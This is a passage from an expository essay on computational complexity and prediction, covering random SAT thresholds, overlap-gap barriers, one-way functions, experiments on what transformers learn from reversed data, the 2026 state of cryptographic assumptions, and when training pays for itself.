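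Pessiland got its name because it has hard problems but no cryptography to make use of them. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) prove that one-way functions don't exist if and only if an efficient learner can imitate every unknown efficient process from examples. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so such a learner would exist there. If the process starts with s bits of hidden information, the learner needs about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations, up to a constant factor, where ε is the allowed forecast error and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 hidden bits and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about a million observations, times the constant.

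This covers the case that Legg called difficult, in which the process and the predictor both have limited computing time. In Pessiland, an observer could learn to predict a polynomial-time agent even on problems that neither can solve, by learning to predict the agent's failures. However, the theorem guarantees only that the learner runs in polynomial time, so it may still take much longer than replay.

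Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that nobody knows which of Impagliazzo's worlds is ours. Impagliazzo thought in 1995 that Cryptomania was the closest, because the RSA cipher seemed secure. If secure cryptography exists, then for every efficient learner there is some efficiently generated prediction task on which it can't do even slightly better than guessing. The survey adds that this doesn't conflict with the success of machine learning, because practical systems aren't guaranteed to learn arbitrary circuits.

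No one has shown that P ≠ NP rules out Heuristica either. The closest result concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions such as whether some smaller circuit gives the right output for every input. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ even in the worst case. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that lowering that bound to polynomial time is equivalent to solving a problem about how well programs can compress strings. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima) describes the step from average-case hardness to one-way functions as another long-standing open question.

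The theory also offers few results about particular distributions. Bogdanov and Trevisan call its application to natural problems an outstanding open question, so most of what researchers know about random formulas comes from experiments and from calculations specific to those formulas.

### Random 3-SAT

To make a random 3-SAT formula, choose three of the n variables for each clause and put "not" in front of each with probability 1/2. A clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with m clauses has

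$2^n (7/8)^m$

solutions on average. This falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, so in large formulas above that ratio a solution is very unlikely. In fact solutions usually disappear earlier. Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina calculated in 2002 that the threshold is about 4.27. With 100 variables and 427 clauses the average is still about 220,000 solutions, but roughly half of the formulas have none, and a minority with very many solutions raise the average.

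An observer can often predict a solver's success from the number of clauses per variable. A large random formula with 3.5 clauses per variable almost certainly has a solution, and one with 5 almost certainly doesn't. The forecast is uncertain only near the threshold of about 4.27, where David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that solver effort also peaks. When there are few clauses, most early guesses can still lead to a solution, and when there are many, each wrong guess soon produces a contradiction. Near the threshold, a wrong guess can remain plausible until the solver has set many more variables, and the solver then has to rule out every way of continuing from it.

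The height of the peak depends on the method and on whether the task is to find a solution or prove that none exists. In 2001 Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen reported that their solver could prove that formulas near the threshold had no solution for up to about 700 variables. A year later, Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina presented survey propagation, a method that found solutions for formulas with a million variables at ratios of about 4.2 but can't show that a formula has no solution. Being close to the threshold therefore doesn't by itself make a solution hard to find.

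#### A large backbone

Rémi Monasson and colleagues studied the backbone near the threshold in 1999. They extended the definition to formulas without a solution by using the assignments that break the fewest clauses. In large 3-SAT formulas, the backbone jumps at the threshold from a negligible share of the variables to a substantial one. In 2-SAT, where the threshold is 1 clause per variable, it grows gradually from zero. They also tested mixtures of two- and three-variable clauses. When up to about 40% of the clauses had three variables, the backbone grew gradually and the solver's effort rose roughly in proportion to n. With a higher share, the backbone jumped and the effort grew exponentially.

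A short calculation shows why a formula that has a solution can have a large backbone only near the threshold. Suppose 80% of the variables are in the backbone. A new random clause contradicts the backbone if all three of its variables belong to it and all three have the wrong sign, which has a probability of

$0.8^3 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.064$

Fifty new clauses would then leave the formula without a solution at least 96% of the time. For a formula with a million variables, fifty clauses hardly change the ratio of clauses to variables, so that ratio must already have been almost at the threshold.

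If 80 of 100 variables are in the backbone, the goal alone reduces the possible answers from $2^{100}$ to at most $2^{20}$. But to confirm that a variable is in the backbone, an observer has to prove that the formula has no solution with the opposite value, and such proofs take longest near the threshold. The solver has the same difficulty, since if it guesses ten backbone variables at random, it gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts. A goal can therefore determine most of an answer and still be of little use to someone who has to predict it quickly.

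### When similar instances don't help

An observer who can't solve an instance might try slightly adjusting the known answer to a similar one. For some random problems, there are mathematical reasons to expect this to fail.

Suppose any two of $n$ people are friends with probability 1/2, and the goal is to find a large group of mutual friends. The largest group has about $2\log_2 n$ members. A simple method keeps adding anyone who is friends with everybody chosen so far. Each addition rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so the method stops at about $\log_2 n$ members.

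Now consider two groups with $\alpha \log_2 n$ members each, $\beta \log_2 n$ of whom belong to both. The expected number of such pairs is roughly

$2^{(2\alpha - \beta - \alpha^2 + \beta^2/2)(\log_2 n)^2}$

The terms 2α − β come from the number of ways to choose the people, and the other two terms come from the probability that all the necessary friendships exist. When β = 1, the bracket equals 2α − α² − 1/2, which is negative if α is greater than 1 + 1/√2, or about 1.71. So in a large network, two groups above that size almost always share either clearly more or clearly fewer than $\log_2 n$ members.

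This is an example of the overlap gap property. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced the approach, according to *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025), and used it to refute a conjecture that local algorithms could find the largest independent sets in certain random networks. (An independent set is a group with no links between its members.) The gap is an obstacle to stable algorithms, which *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) defines as those whose outputs stay close when the instances are close. The argument goes as follows:

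1. Start with one network of friends and redraw the friendships a few at a time, until the whole network is new.
2. A stable algorithm's group changes only slightly at each step.
3. The last group shares almost nobody with the first, because the two networks are independent.
4. At some step, the current group must therefore share about $\log_2 n$ members with the first.
5. The same calculation shows that two groups above the critical size almost never do this, even when they come from different stages of the redrawing. The algorithm must have returned a smaller group at some step.

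Therefore, no stable algorithm can reliably find groups larger than $1.71\log_2 n$, a result that *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) gives as an illustration. The 2025 paper on independent sets lists local algorithms, gradient descent and low-depth Boolean circuits among the many common methods that are stable on random instances. *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) describes extensions that compare many solutions at once, and related barriers for online algorithms, which must make each decision before they see the rest of the input.

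The gap doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) gives examples of easy problems that have it. Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm showed that one such problem is finding the shortest path between two points in certain random networks. Random systems of equations, each fixing whether a set of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, can also have widely separated clusters of solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves them. Elimination isn't stable, since changing one equation can change the whole solution. A trained network could succeed if it learned such a method, but would fail if it mainly adapted answers from similar examples.

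#### Disorder chaos

Disorder chaos is a more direct obstacle to analogy. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every pair among N people has a random score, positive or negative. The goal is to find the division into two camps that maximizes the total score within camps minus the total between them. Sourav Chatterjee proved in 2009 that this model has disorder chaos. When N is large and a small fixed share of the scores is redrawn, good divisions for the old and new versions typically agree on only about half of the people. Two unrelated divisions would agree as often, so knowing a good division for the old version hardly helps an observer predict one for the new version.

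Good divisions can be easy to find despite chaos. In 2019 Andrea Montanari presented a polynomial-time algorithm that gets within any fixed percentage of the best score, assuming the model has no overlap gap. The observer can run this algorithm on the new version, but it will probably not find the same division as another program.

The best score is much more predictable. If the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it is about $0.763N^{3/2}$, or roughly 763,000 for 10,000 people. Redrawing some of the scores barely changes it.

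### Forecasting a tour's length

Random delivery maps show the same contrast between the score and the solution. In 1959 Jillian Beardwood, John Halton and John Hammersley proved that the shortest tour through n random points in an area A has a length close to a constant times $\sqrt{nA}$. Later computer experiments put the constant at about 0.7124. For 1,000 addresses in a square 100 km wide,

$0.7124\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 10{,}000} \approx 2{,}250 \text{ km}$

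Addresses near the edge of the square have fewer neighbours, which makes the real tour a few per cent longer. The observer doesn't need to examine any of the roughly $10^{2564}$ possible tours.

The length varies little because no single address matters much. Neighbouring addresses are typically about $\sqrt{A/n}$ apart, so moving one changes the shortest tour by an amount of about that size. The n separate effects partly cancel, and together they produce a typical variation of about

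$\sqrt{n} \times \sqrt{A/n} = \sqrt{A}$

up to a constant factor. This doesn't grow with n, while the tour does. With four times as many addresses, the tour is twice as long and the percentage error is about half as large.

An observer can use the formula for any planner that finds nearly shortest tours, but they need to know how the addresses are distributed. If all 1,000 are in one quarter of the square, the predicted length falls by half. The formula gives the same answer for every map with the same n and A, so an observer can't use it to reconstruct the route road by road, as they could with exact predictions. A predictor would have to explain some of the few per cent that the formula misses to show any insight into a particular map.

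### Why solvers succeed on industrial formulas

Engineers use SAT solvers to check, for example, whether a chip can reach an error state within 50 steps. Solvers can often handle the resulting formulas even when they have millions of variables, although a random formula with 700 variables can be very hard. People design parts of chips and programs to work in an orderly way, and researchers have tried to measure how this structure helps solvers.

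One candidate is a backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the formula easy. In

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or w) and (x or not y or not z)

the variable x is a backdoor. Setting it to 0 leaves (y or z) and (not y or not z), and setting it to 1 leaves (y or w). Both are 2-SAT formulas. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced the idea in 2003 and found that a logistics formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12. A solver that knew which 12 they were could try all 4,096 settings. For random 3-SAT near the threshold, Yannet Interian's estimate was roughly 30% of the variables, or about 210 out of 700.

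A small backdoor can still be hard to find, since there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783. Solvers tend to choose variables that appeared in recent contradictions, and they restart often, which may lead them to a backdoor early without searching through these sets. An observer who was told the right 12 values could solve the formula almost at once. But an observer who has only the formula must find them as the solver does, so the backdoor makes the problem easier for both without necessarily giving the observer a shortcut.

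The other main candidate is community structure. Two variables are linked if they appear in the same clause, and a formula has strong community structure if its variables form groups with many links inside them and few between them. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found this structure in most industrial formulas but not in random ones. It also found that the clauses solvers learn tend to connect different communities, which weakens the structure as the search goes on.

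*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) accepts that solvers tend to be faster on formulas with stronger community structure, but argues that this structure can't fully explain their speed. SAT remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure, because any hard formula can be copied many times with separate variables. Each copy is then a community with no links to the others, but solving the new formula still requires solving the original. The paper also proves that random formulas imitating the community structure of industrial ones usually need exponentially long proofs of the kind that clause-learning solvers produce, provided they have relatively few communities. Its experiments suggest that this remains true with many more communities.

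*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) made a broader comparison, measuring backdoors, backbones, treewidth and community structure in nearly 7,000 industrial and specially designed formulas. Each measure correlated only weakly with solving time, though certain combinations predicted it much better. So structure does seem to matter, but no single measure is enough to predict whether a particular industrial formula will be easy. The claim that industrial formulas are often easy rests mainly on how solvers have performed on them.

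### What gets into the record

Data on past outcomes comes mostly from problems that someone solved. A company's archive of timetables, for example, doesn't contain the one its solver failed to find. This selection removes the hardest instances, but the rest can still be hard for a predictor with less time than the original solver had.

Suppose the share of 100-variable formulas that take a solver more than T steps is exactly $100/\sqrt{T}$, as the earlier example of Levin's definition allows. If the solver stops after $10^8$ steps, the archive leaves out 1% of the formulas. A predictor that runs the same method for $10^6$ steps fails on 9% of the formulas in the archive, and one that runs it for $10^5$ steps fails on 31%.

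People may also leave out the easy problems. Organisers of solver competitions often discard formulas that every solver finishes quickly, and mathematicians rarely publish routine calculations. If the archive in the example also left out everything that took fewer than $10^6$ steps, the predictor with $10^6$ steps would fail on every formula in it, even though it can solve 90% of the formulas that the solver originally received.

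The solver's method also affects which instances remain. Local search can find a solution but can't prove that none exists, so an archive of its solved instances contains only satisfiable formulas. Near the random 3-SAT threshold, this excludes about half of the formulas. Many of the rest have large backbones, which are sets of variables that take the same value in every solution, and a predictor still has to find those values.

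Selection could help more in Pessiland. If an efficient process produced both the problems and their recorded answers there, an observer who knew the process could usually recover the random choices behind a problem, and from them an answer. Impagliazzo concludes that nobody in Pessiland can generate hard problems together with their solutions. But "efficient" again means polynomial time. If the original solver worked for a month, the observer's time is guaranteed only to be polynomial in that month's computation, and could exceed it.

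## One-way functions and problems built from their answers

Some hard problems can be built from their answers, so whoever writes one can record its answer without solving it. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors of the product. If one-way functions exist, anyone can produce unlimited such problems, and no efficient predictor can solve more than a tiny share of them, however much data it trains on.

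### What makes a function one-way

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute and hard to invert. Easy means that a polynomial-time program computes f(x) from any n-bit input x. Hard means that every polynomial-time program A that receives f(x), for a randomly chosen x, almost always fails to find an input with the same output:

$\Pr_x[\,f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\,] < 1/n^c$

for every constant c, once n is large enough. Because x is random, typical outputs must be hard to invert.

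*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this definition, which lets A consult polynomial-length advice for each input size, even if preparing that advice took unlimited computation. The weights of a trained network can serve as this advice, so if f is one-way in this sense, no amount of training can produce a network of polynomial size that inverts it.

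One-way functions exist exactly when someone can generate hard problems together with their solutions. Given a one-way function f, someone can choose x, compute y = f(x) and ask others to find an input that gives y. Conversely, suppose a program uses random bits r to produce a hard problem and its solution, and let f(r) be the problem alone. Anyone who could invert f could find random bits that produce the same problem, then run the program on them to get a solution. Because the problems are hard, f must be one-way.

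Such problems can make prediction far harder than Kosoy's argument suggests. Suppose an agent multiplies two secret primes, publishes the product, and later has the goal of printing the factors. It only has to look them up in its memory. An observer who knows the goal and the product but lacks that memory can't replay the agent, so they have to factor the product, which takes vastly more computation than the agent used.

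### Two primes and their product

To multiply 53 by 71, a person works out four single-digit products and adds them up to get 3,763. Someone who receives only 3,763 can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and succeeds at the 16th prime, 53. With longer primes, the gap grows quickly:

| Digits in each prime | Single-digit products needed to multiply | Primes of up to that length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
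| 4 | 16 | 1,229 |
| 10 | 100 | 455,052,511 |
| 135 | 18,225 | about $3 \times 10^{132}$ |

Better methods than trying every prime can handle even the last row. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number with 270 digits. But Scientific American notes that RSA keys in use have at least about 2,000 bits. Going from 896 to 2,048 bits makes multiplying the primes take only about five times as long, but it multiplies the work of factoring by about 35 billion. The factoring estimate comes from the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published method for large numbers of this kind.

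### Why the order of a text matters

Predicting the last number in "53, 71, 3763" takes only multiplication, but predicting what follows the first number in "3763, 53, 71" requires factoring, even though both lines contain the same information. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post about GPTs, Tom Shlomi pointed out that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. He argued that a good enough predictor of texts that list a circuit's output before its input could solve any NP problem.

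Suppose a writer picks random values for x, y and z in the three-variable formula from earlier, checks whether they make it true, and writes down the formula, the result (1 for true) and the values, in that order. Given the formula and a 1, a perfect predictor gives x=0 a probability of 1/2, since one of the two solutions has x=0. After x=0, it gives y=1 and z=1 a probability of 1 each, so following its predictions solves the formula.

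Training on such text would put little pressure on a predictor to become perfect. Random values almost never satisfy a large formula with few solutions, so a predictor that can't solve the formula incurs almost no extra loss. By contrast, every line of a text built from a hash function contains a hard problem with its answer, because every input gives an output to invert. An efficient algorithm can generate text full of hard problems with their answers only if one-way functions exist. Shlomi thought that "GPT-9" would almost certainly not learn to solve NP problems, but he attributed this to the limits of training and architecture rather than to the loss.

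Shlomi also suggested that a predictor trained on chess records that list the winner before the moves could play at a superhuman level if told that its side wins. Another commenter replied that the predictor would still be matching patterns in human games. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose move B 10% of the time and win 90% of those. Among the games they win, B appears in 0.09/0.54, or about 17%. So telling the predictor that its side wins improves its play, but it would still choose the weaker move most of the time.

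### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues separate what a model can learn from what looks random to it. For data X and a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimizes

$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]$

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average loss. With the best program, the second term is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$, which measures how unpredictable the data remains. The program's length is the epiplexity $S_T(X)$, which measures how much structure the observer has learned. In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training networks. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, so a loss that keeps falling for a long time indicates a lot of learned structure.

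A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. If a generator turns 128 bits into a million, an observer with unlimited computation could treat the string as 128 bits of information. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the entropy of such strings is close to their full length, and their epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer can learn from them, is close to a constant. The strings therefore look like almost pure noise to these observers.

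Their Theorem 13 is about order. Let f be a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that gives every n-bit string as the output of exactly one input. Choose X at random and let Y = f(X). Let H be the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers, with H(X | Y) the entropy of X for an observer who has already seen Y. Then

$[H(Y) + H(X \mid Y)] - [H(X) + H(Y \mid X)] > \omega(\log n)$

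Polynomial-time observers have a higher total loss when they predict the output before the input than in the reverse order. As n grows, the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. Observers with unlimited computation would have a total loss of n bits in either order.

If a fast model predicted X from Y with an average loss of only $c \log_2 n$ bits, it would give the right input an average probability of at least $1/n^c$. A guess drawn from the model would then be right at least that often, so the function would not be one-way.

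#### Rule 30, forwards and backwards

Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change at once by a fixed rule. Under rule 30, a cell's new value is the old value of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. On a ring of five cells, 01101 becomes 01001.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on eight steps of rule 30. Its loss reached the lowest possible value when it predicted the end from the start, but stayed above that value when it predicted the start from the end.

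Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30 as a conjectured one-way function, but a fixed number of steps is easy to undo. In the five-cell example, guessing the last two old cells is enough to work out the others from right to left, because the rule gives each cell's old left neighbour. Only one of the four possible guesses is consistent all the way round. For eight steps, it is enough to guess 16 neighbouring cells, which takes at most 65,536 guesses however long the row is. A method for undoing the steps therefore exists, and the backward gap shows that this transformer didn't learn it. Rule 30 could still be one-way if the number of steps grows with the row.

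Even the forward direction can be too hard for a network that must answer at once. In another experiment, models had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. They learned rule 15, whose patterns repeat, almost immediately. They made no progress on rule 30, although simulating it step by step takes only 3,072 cell updates (48 × 64). On rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss fell slowly and the epiplexity was highest.

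Another test on Rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct model did better, apparently by learning how the patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the second model suddenly became better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. Its estimated program was also much shorter, so in this case the shortcut was more complicated than working through every step.

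#### Learning to infer what is missing

Another experiment resembles the earlier proposal to train models on hash functions of gradually increasing strength. Finzi and colleagues ran four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, hid the first h starting cells, and had a model predict the result one cell at a time. The lowest possible loss is h bits, but up to h + 8 cells of the result depend on the hidden ones. To reach that minimum, the model has to infer the hidden cells from earlier cells of the result.

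The loss converged to h bits, and the model's epiplexity rose as it had to infer more. But the computation required grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model tested all $2^h$ possibilities. The program that generated the data did no such search. The result supports both Yudkowsky's claim that a predictor can learn an ability the writer didn't use and Christiano and Kulveit's doubts about how far such learning can go, since each extra hidden cell multiplies the computation needed.

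Inference was much easier in a test with sequences of eight symbols. A random table set the probability of each symbol following another, and the model received only part of the table. If 30 of the 40 A's so far came right before a B, the model could estimate the missing probability of B after A at 75%. Models first learned to use the entries they were given, then to estimate the others by counting. Here too, they learned a method that wasn't needed to generate the data.

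#### Chess games that start with the final board

Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from Lichess in two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final board, which a simple program can compute from the moves. The other gave the board first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The board adds no information in either format, because the moves determine it.

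Given enough computation, the models that saw the board first had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, but with little computation there was no difference. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on two further tasks. The board-first models were about as accurate at finding the best move in chess puzzles and clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead. Both tasks start from a written board position, as the board-first games did, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the gain.

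We can't tell from a target's difficulty alone how much a model will learn from it. Reversing chess games raises the loss, and the model learns more. Pseudorandom strings also raise the loss, but the model learns almost nothing from them. In samples of equal size, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, followed by chess. Images contained the most total information but the least structure, and over 99% of that information was random to the models. The team warns that epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any particular new task, since a model may learn structure the task doesn't use.

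### Functions that no efficient learner can predict

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had shown how to build a pseudorandom function from such a generator. Suppose the generator turns a secret key into two new keys, a left one and a right one. To compute the function on the input 101, run the generator on the secret key and take the right key, run it on that key and take the left one, then run it once more and take the right one. With 128-bit inputs there are $2^{128}$ possible outputs, but computing one takes only 128 runs of the generator.

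Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, even if it chooses the inputs. If a learner could study a million examples and then predict the first bit of new outputs with 51% accuracy, anyone could use it to tell the function from coin flips, on which it would be right only 50% of the time. So no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance, whatever its architecture or training method. The barrier is computational, because a few outputs usually contain enough information to identify the key.

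In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that quite simple functions can be unlearnable in this way, if factoring is hard. In a tiny version of RSA, for example, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 4 becomes 31 and 5 becomes 26. An attacker can therefore make as many pairs of encrypted and original numbers as they like. If a learner trained on such pairs could predict the original of a new encrypted number, the attacker could use it to break the cipher.

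The owner decrypts 31 by raising it to the secret power 7. Kearns and Valiant gave the learner most of this calculation by including 31 and its repeated squares in the input, which are 31, 4 and 16 after taking remainders. Decryption then only requires multiplying the right ones, and 31 × 4 × 16 leaves a remainder of 4. Boolean formulas can do this, and so can shallow threshold circuits, which resemble neural networks with few layers. If RSA is secure, no efficient learner can predict even the last bit of the original number noticeably better than chance. The result covers functions with random secret keys, so it doesn't show that ordinary text or chess games contain anything similar.

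### Parity, noise and gradient descent

Suppose a label depends on whether a secret subset of n input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each example gives an equation about which bits belong to the subset, so Gaussian elimination can usually find the subset from slightly more than n examples.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, elimination combines the errors along with the equations. A sum of 20 labels is correct only about 50.6% of the time, since $(1 + 0.8^{20})/2 \approx 0.506$. In 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found an algorithm that needs roughly $2^{n/\log n}$ steps, which is still more than polynomial. Cryptographers have built ciphers on the assumption that no polynomial-time method exists. Learning with errors, the problem behind many newer ciphers, is similar but uses remainders after division by a larger number.

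Gradient descent has trouble with large parities even without noise. Write every bit and label as +1 or −1. For each weight, let g(x) be how much the network's output on x changes when that weight changes. With squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset is the average of y·g(x), where y is the label. There are $2^n$ possible subsets, and the squares of these averages over all of them add up to the average of g². For a typical subset, the useful signal is therefore only about

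$2^{-n/2}$

times the typical size of g. For 30 bits, that is 0.00003, and training needs about a billion examples to distinguish it from chance variation. For 100 bits, it needs about $10^{30}$.

Smaller parities are easier to learn. If only 3 of 30 bits matter, there are just 4,060 possible subsets, so the signal is much stronger. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that networks can learn large parities if the training text includes the steps of the calculation, such as the running parity after each bit. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that a specially designed network, updated on one example at a time, can learn anything that a polynomial-time learner can. So large parities, which may have caused the trouble with learning Nim, are hard for common ways of training ordinary networks but not for every efficient learner, as pseudorandom functions are.

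### How secure the assumptions are in December 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an observer could invert any easily computed function by asking yes-or-no questions about one input bit at a time. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't show that one-way functions exist, since P ≠ NP also holds in Pessiland, Impagliazzo's hypothetical world without them. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't rule out one-way functions, because they only have to resist polynomial-time attacks.

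Levin described a specific function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. It treats part of its input as a short program and runs that program on the rest for a limited time. It is hard to invert because some share of its inputs contain the program for that other one-way function. Practical ciphers rely on particular candidate one-way functions, and several of these have become weaker in 2026.

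#### Published results

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor old 1024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures with them. As of that 9 November report, keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Factoring was already a poor long-term candidate, because Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could do it in polynomial time.

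Cryptographers have therefore been moving to post-quantum schemes, which use problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. Many involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, that halves its effective key size. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, adds that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that the AI model that found the attack worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency.

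In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. For a fixed number of components, each of size n, it takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, only slightly more than polynomial. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside experts, concludes that the attack is far from breaking the current standards. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The standards also keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, whereas the algorithm's advantage appears as n grows.

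Anthropic reported no faster attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It expects the new attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum ciphers while developing standards based on more varied problems.

#### Announced weaknesses and rumours

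In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are mathematical, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results. The affected systems are presumably among the older ones that the new standards will replace, but outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

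Claims that an AI lab has broken 2,048-bit RSA remain rumours. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 30 November that Germany's information security agency was examining them. As of 28 November, America 2.0's draft tracker, *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), had found no published factoring method or demonstration on a full-size key. It quotes Aaronson as writing that the breakthrough he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". The joint statement doesn't mention RSA.

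A practical attack on RSA would make Yudkowsky's list of primes predictable and remove the basis for Kearns and Valiant's result about simple formulas. It wouldn't affect Yudkowsky's hash example, or pseudorandom functions built from other one-way functions. Even if every public-key cipher failed, one-way functions could still exist, a scenario Impagliazzo calls Minicrypt. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), mentions that possibility but hopes that attacks by AI will give people more confidence in the problems that remain unbroken.

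## Whether training can pay for the search in advance

If one-way functions exist, no amount of training makes a network good at inverting them. But many targets aren't ciphers, and for those, amortization is a possible reply to Kosoy. A network can train for months and then choose a chess move in a fraction of a second. Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness also includes earlier computation, so this doesn't contradict her, but it changes how much computation each new prediction takes.

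### When training breaks even

Suppose training costs C, the agent's search costs s per instance, and each prediction by the network costs c. After N instances, searching has cost Ns and the network has cost C + Nc. Training has paid for itself once

$N > C/(s-c)$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery company's planner needs 60 seconds of processor time per map. To train a network, the company runs the planner on a million maps, which takes 60 million seconds, and spends 20 million more adjusting the weights. The network proposes a route in 0.1 seconds, saving 59.9 seconds per map. Training therefore saves processor time overall after 80,000,000/59.9, or about 1.34 million, maps. If the company already had the million solved maps, the upfront time C would fall to 20 million seconds, and training would save time after about 334,000 maps.

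A company that has to make its own training examples uses at least m·s units of computation to make m of them. The network therefore can't reduce total computation until it has made more predictions than it had training examples.

The network will also make mistakes. If any route under 300 km is good enough, the company can check each proposal and run the planner only when the proposal fails. If the network succeeds on a share p of the maps, this method saves ps − c per map on average, and the savings make up for the training after C/(ps − c) maps. That is about 1.67 million maps when p = 0.8 and 160 million when p = 0.01. If the network succeeds on fewer than one in 600 maps, the method never makes up for the training. Shortest tours and best chess moves have no quick check, so the company can't tell when to run the planner and has to accept the errors.

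None of this shows that a network with a small c and a large p exists. Whether one does depends on what a fixed set of weights can do.

### Weights as advice

A trained network's weights can serve as advice, in the sense used in the strict definition of a one-way function. Advice may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. Theorists limit the length of the advice but not the time spent preparing it, so any limit on what advice can achieve applies to every training method.

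A table of all the answers would be perfect advice, but useful advice has to be much shorter. Ten variables allow 960 different three-variable clauses, and so $2^{960}$ formulas, each of which would need its own entry in the table.

Short advice sometimes works very well. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime by calculating with randomly chosen numbers called bases, and an unlucky choice can give the wrong answer. But using the first 12 primes, from 2 to 37, as the bases gives the right answer for every number below $2^{64}$. Mathematicians had to establish this only once, and any program can now use the list.

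Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that every fast randomized algorithm for a yes-or-no problem has advice like this. Repeating the algorithm enough times brings its chance of error on any n-bit input below $1/2^n$. A random string of coin flips then causes less than one error on average across all $2^n$ inputs, so at least one string causes none and can serve as the advice.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

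SAT probably has no such advice. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980, with an improvement by Michael Sipser, that if polynomial-size circuits solved SAT, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

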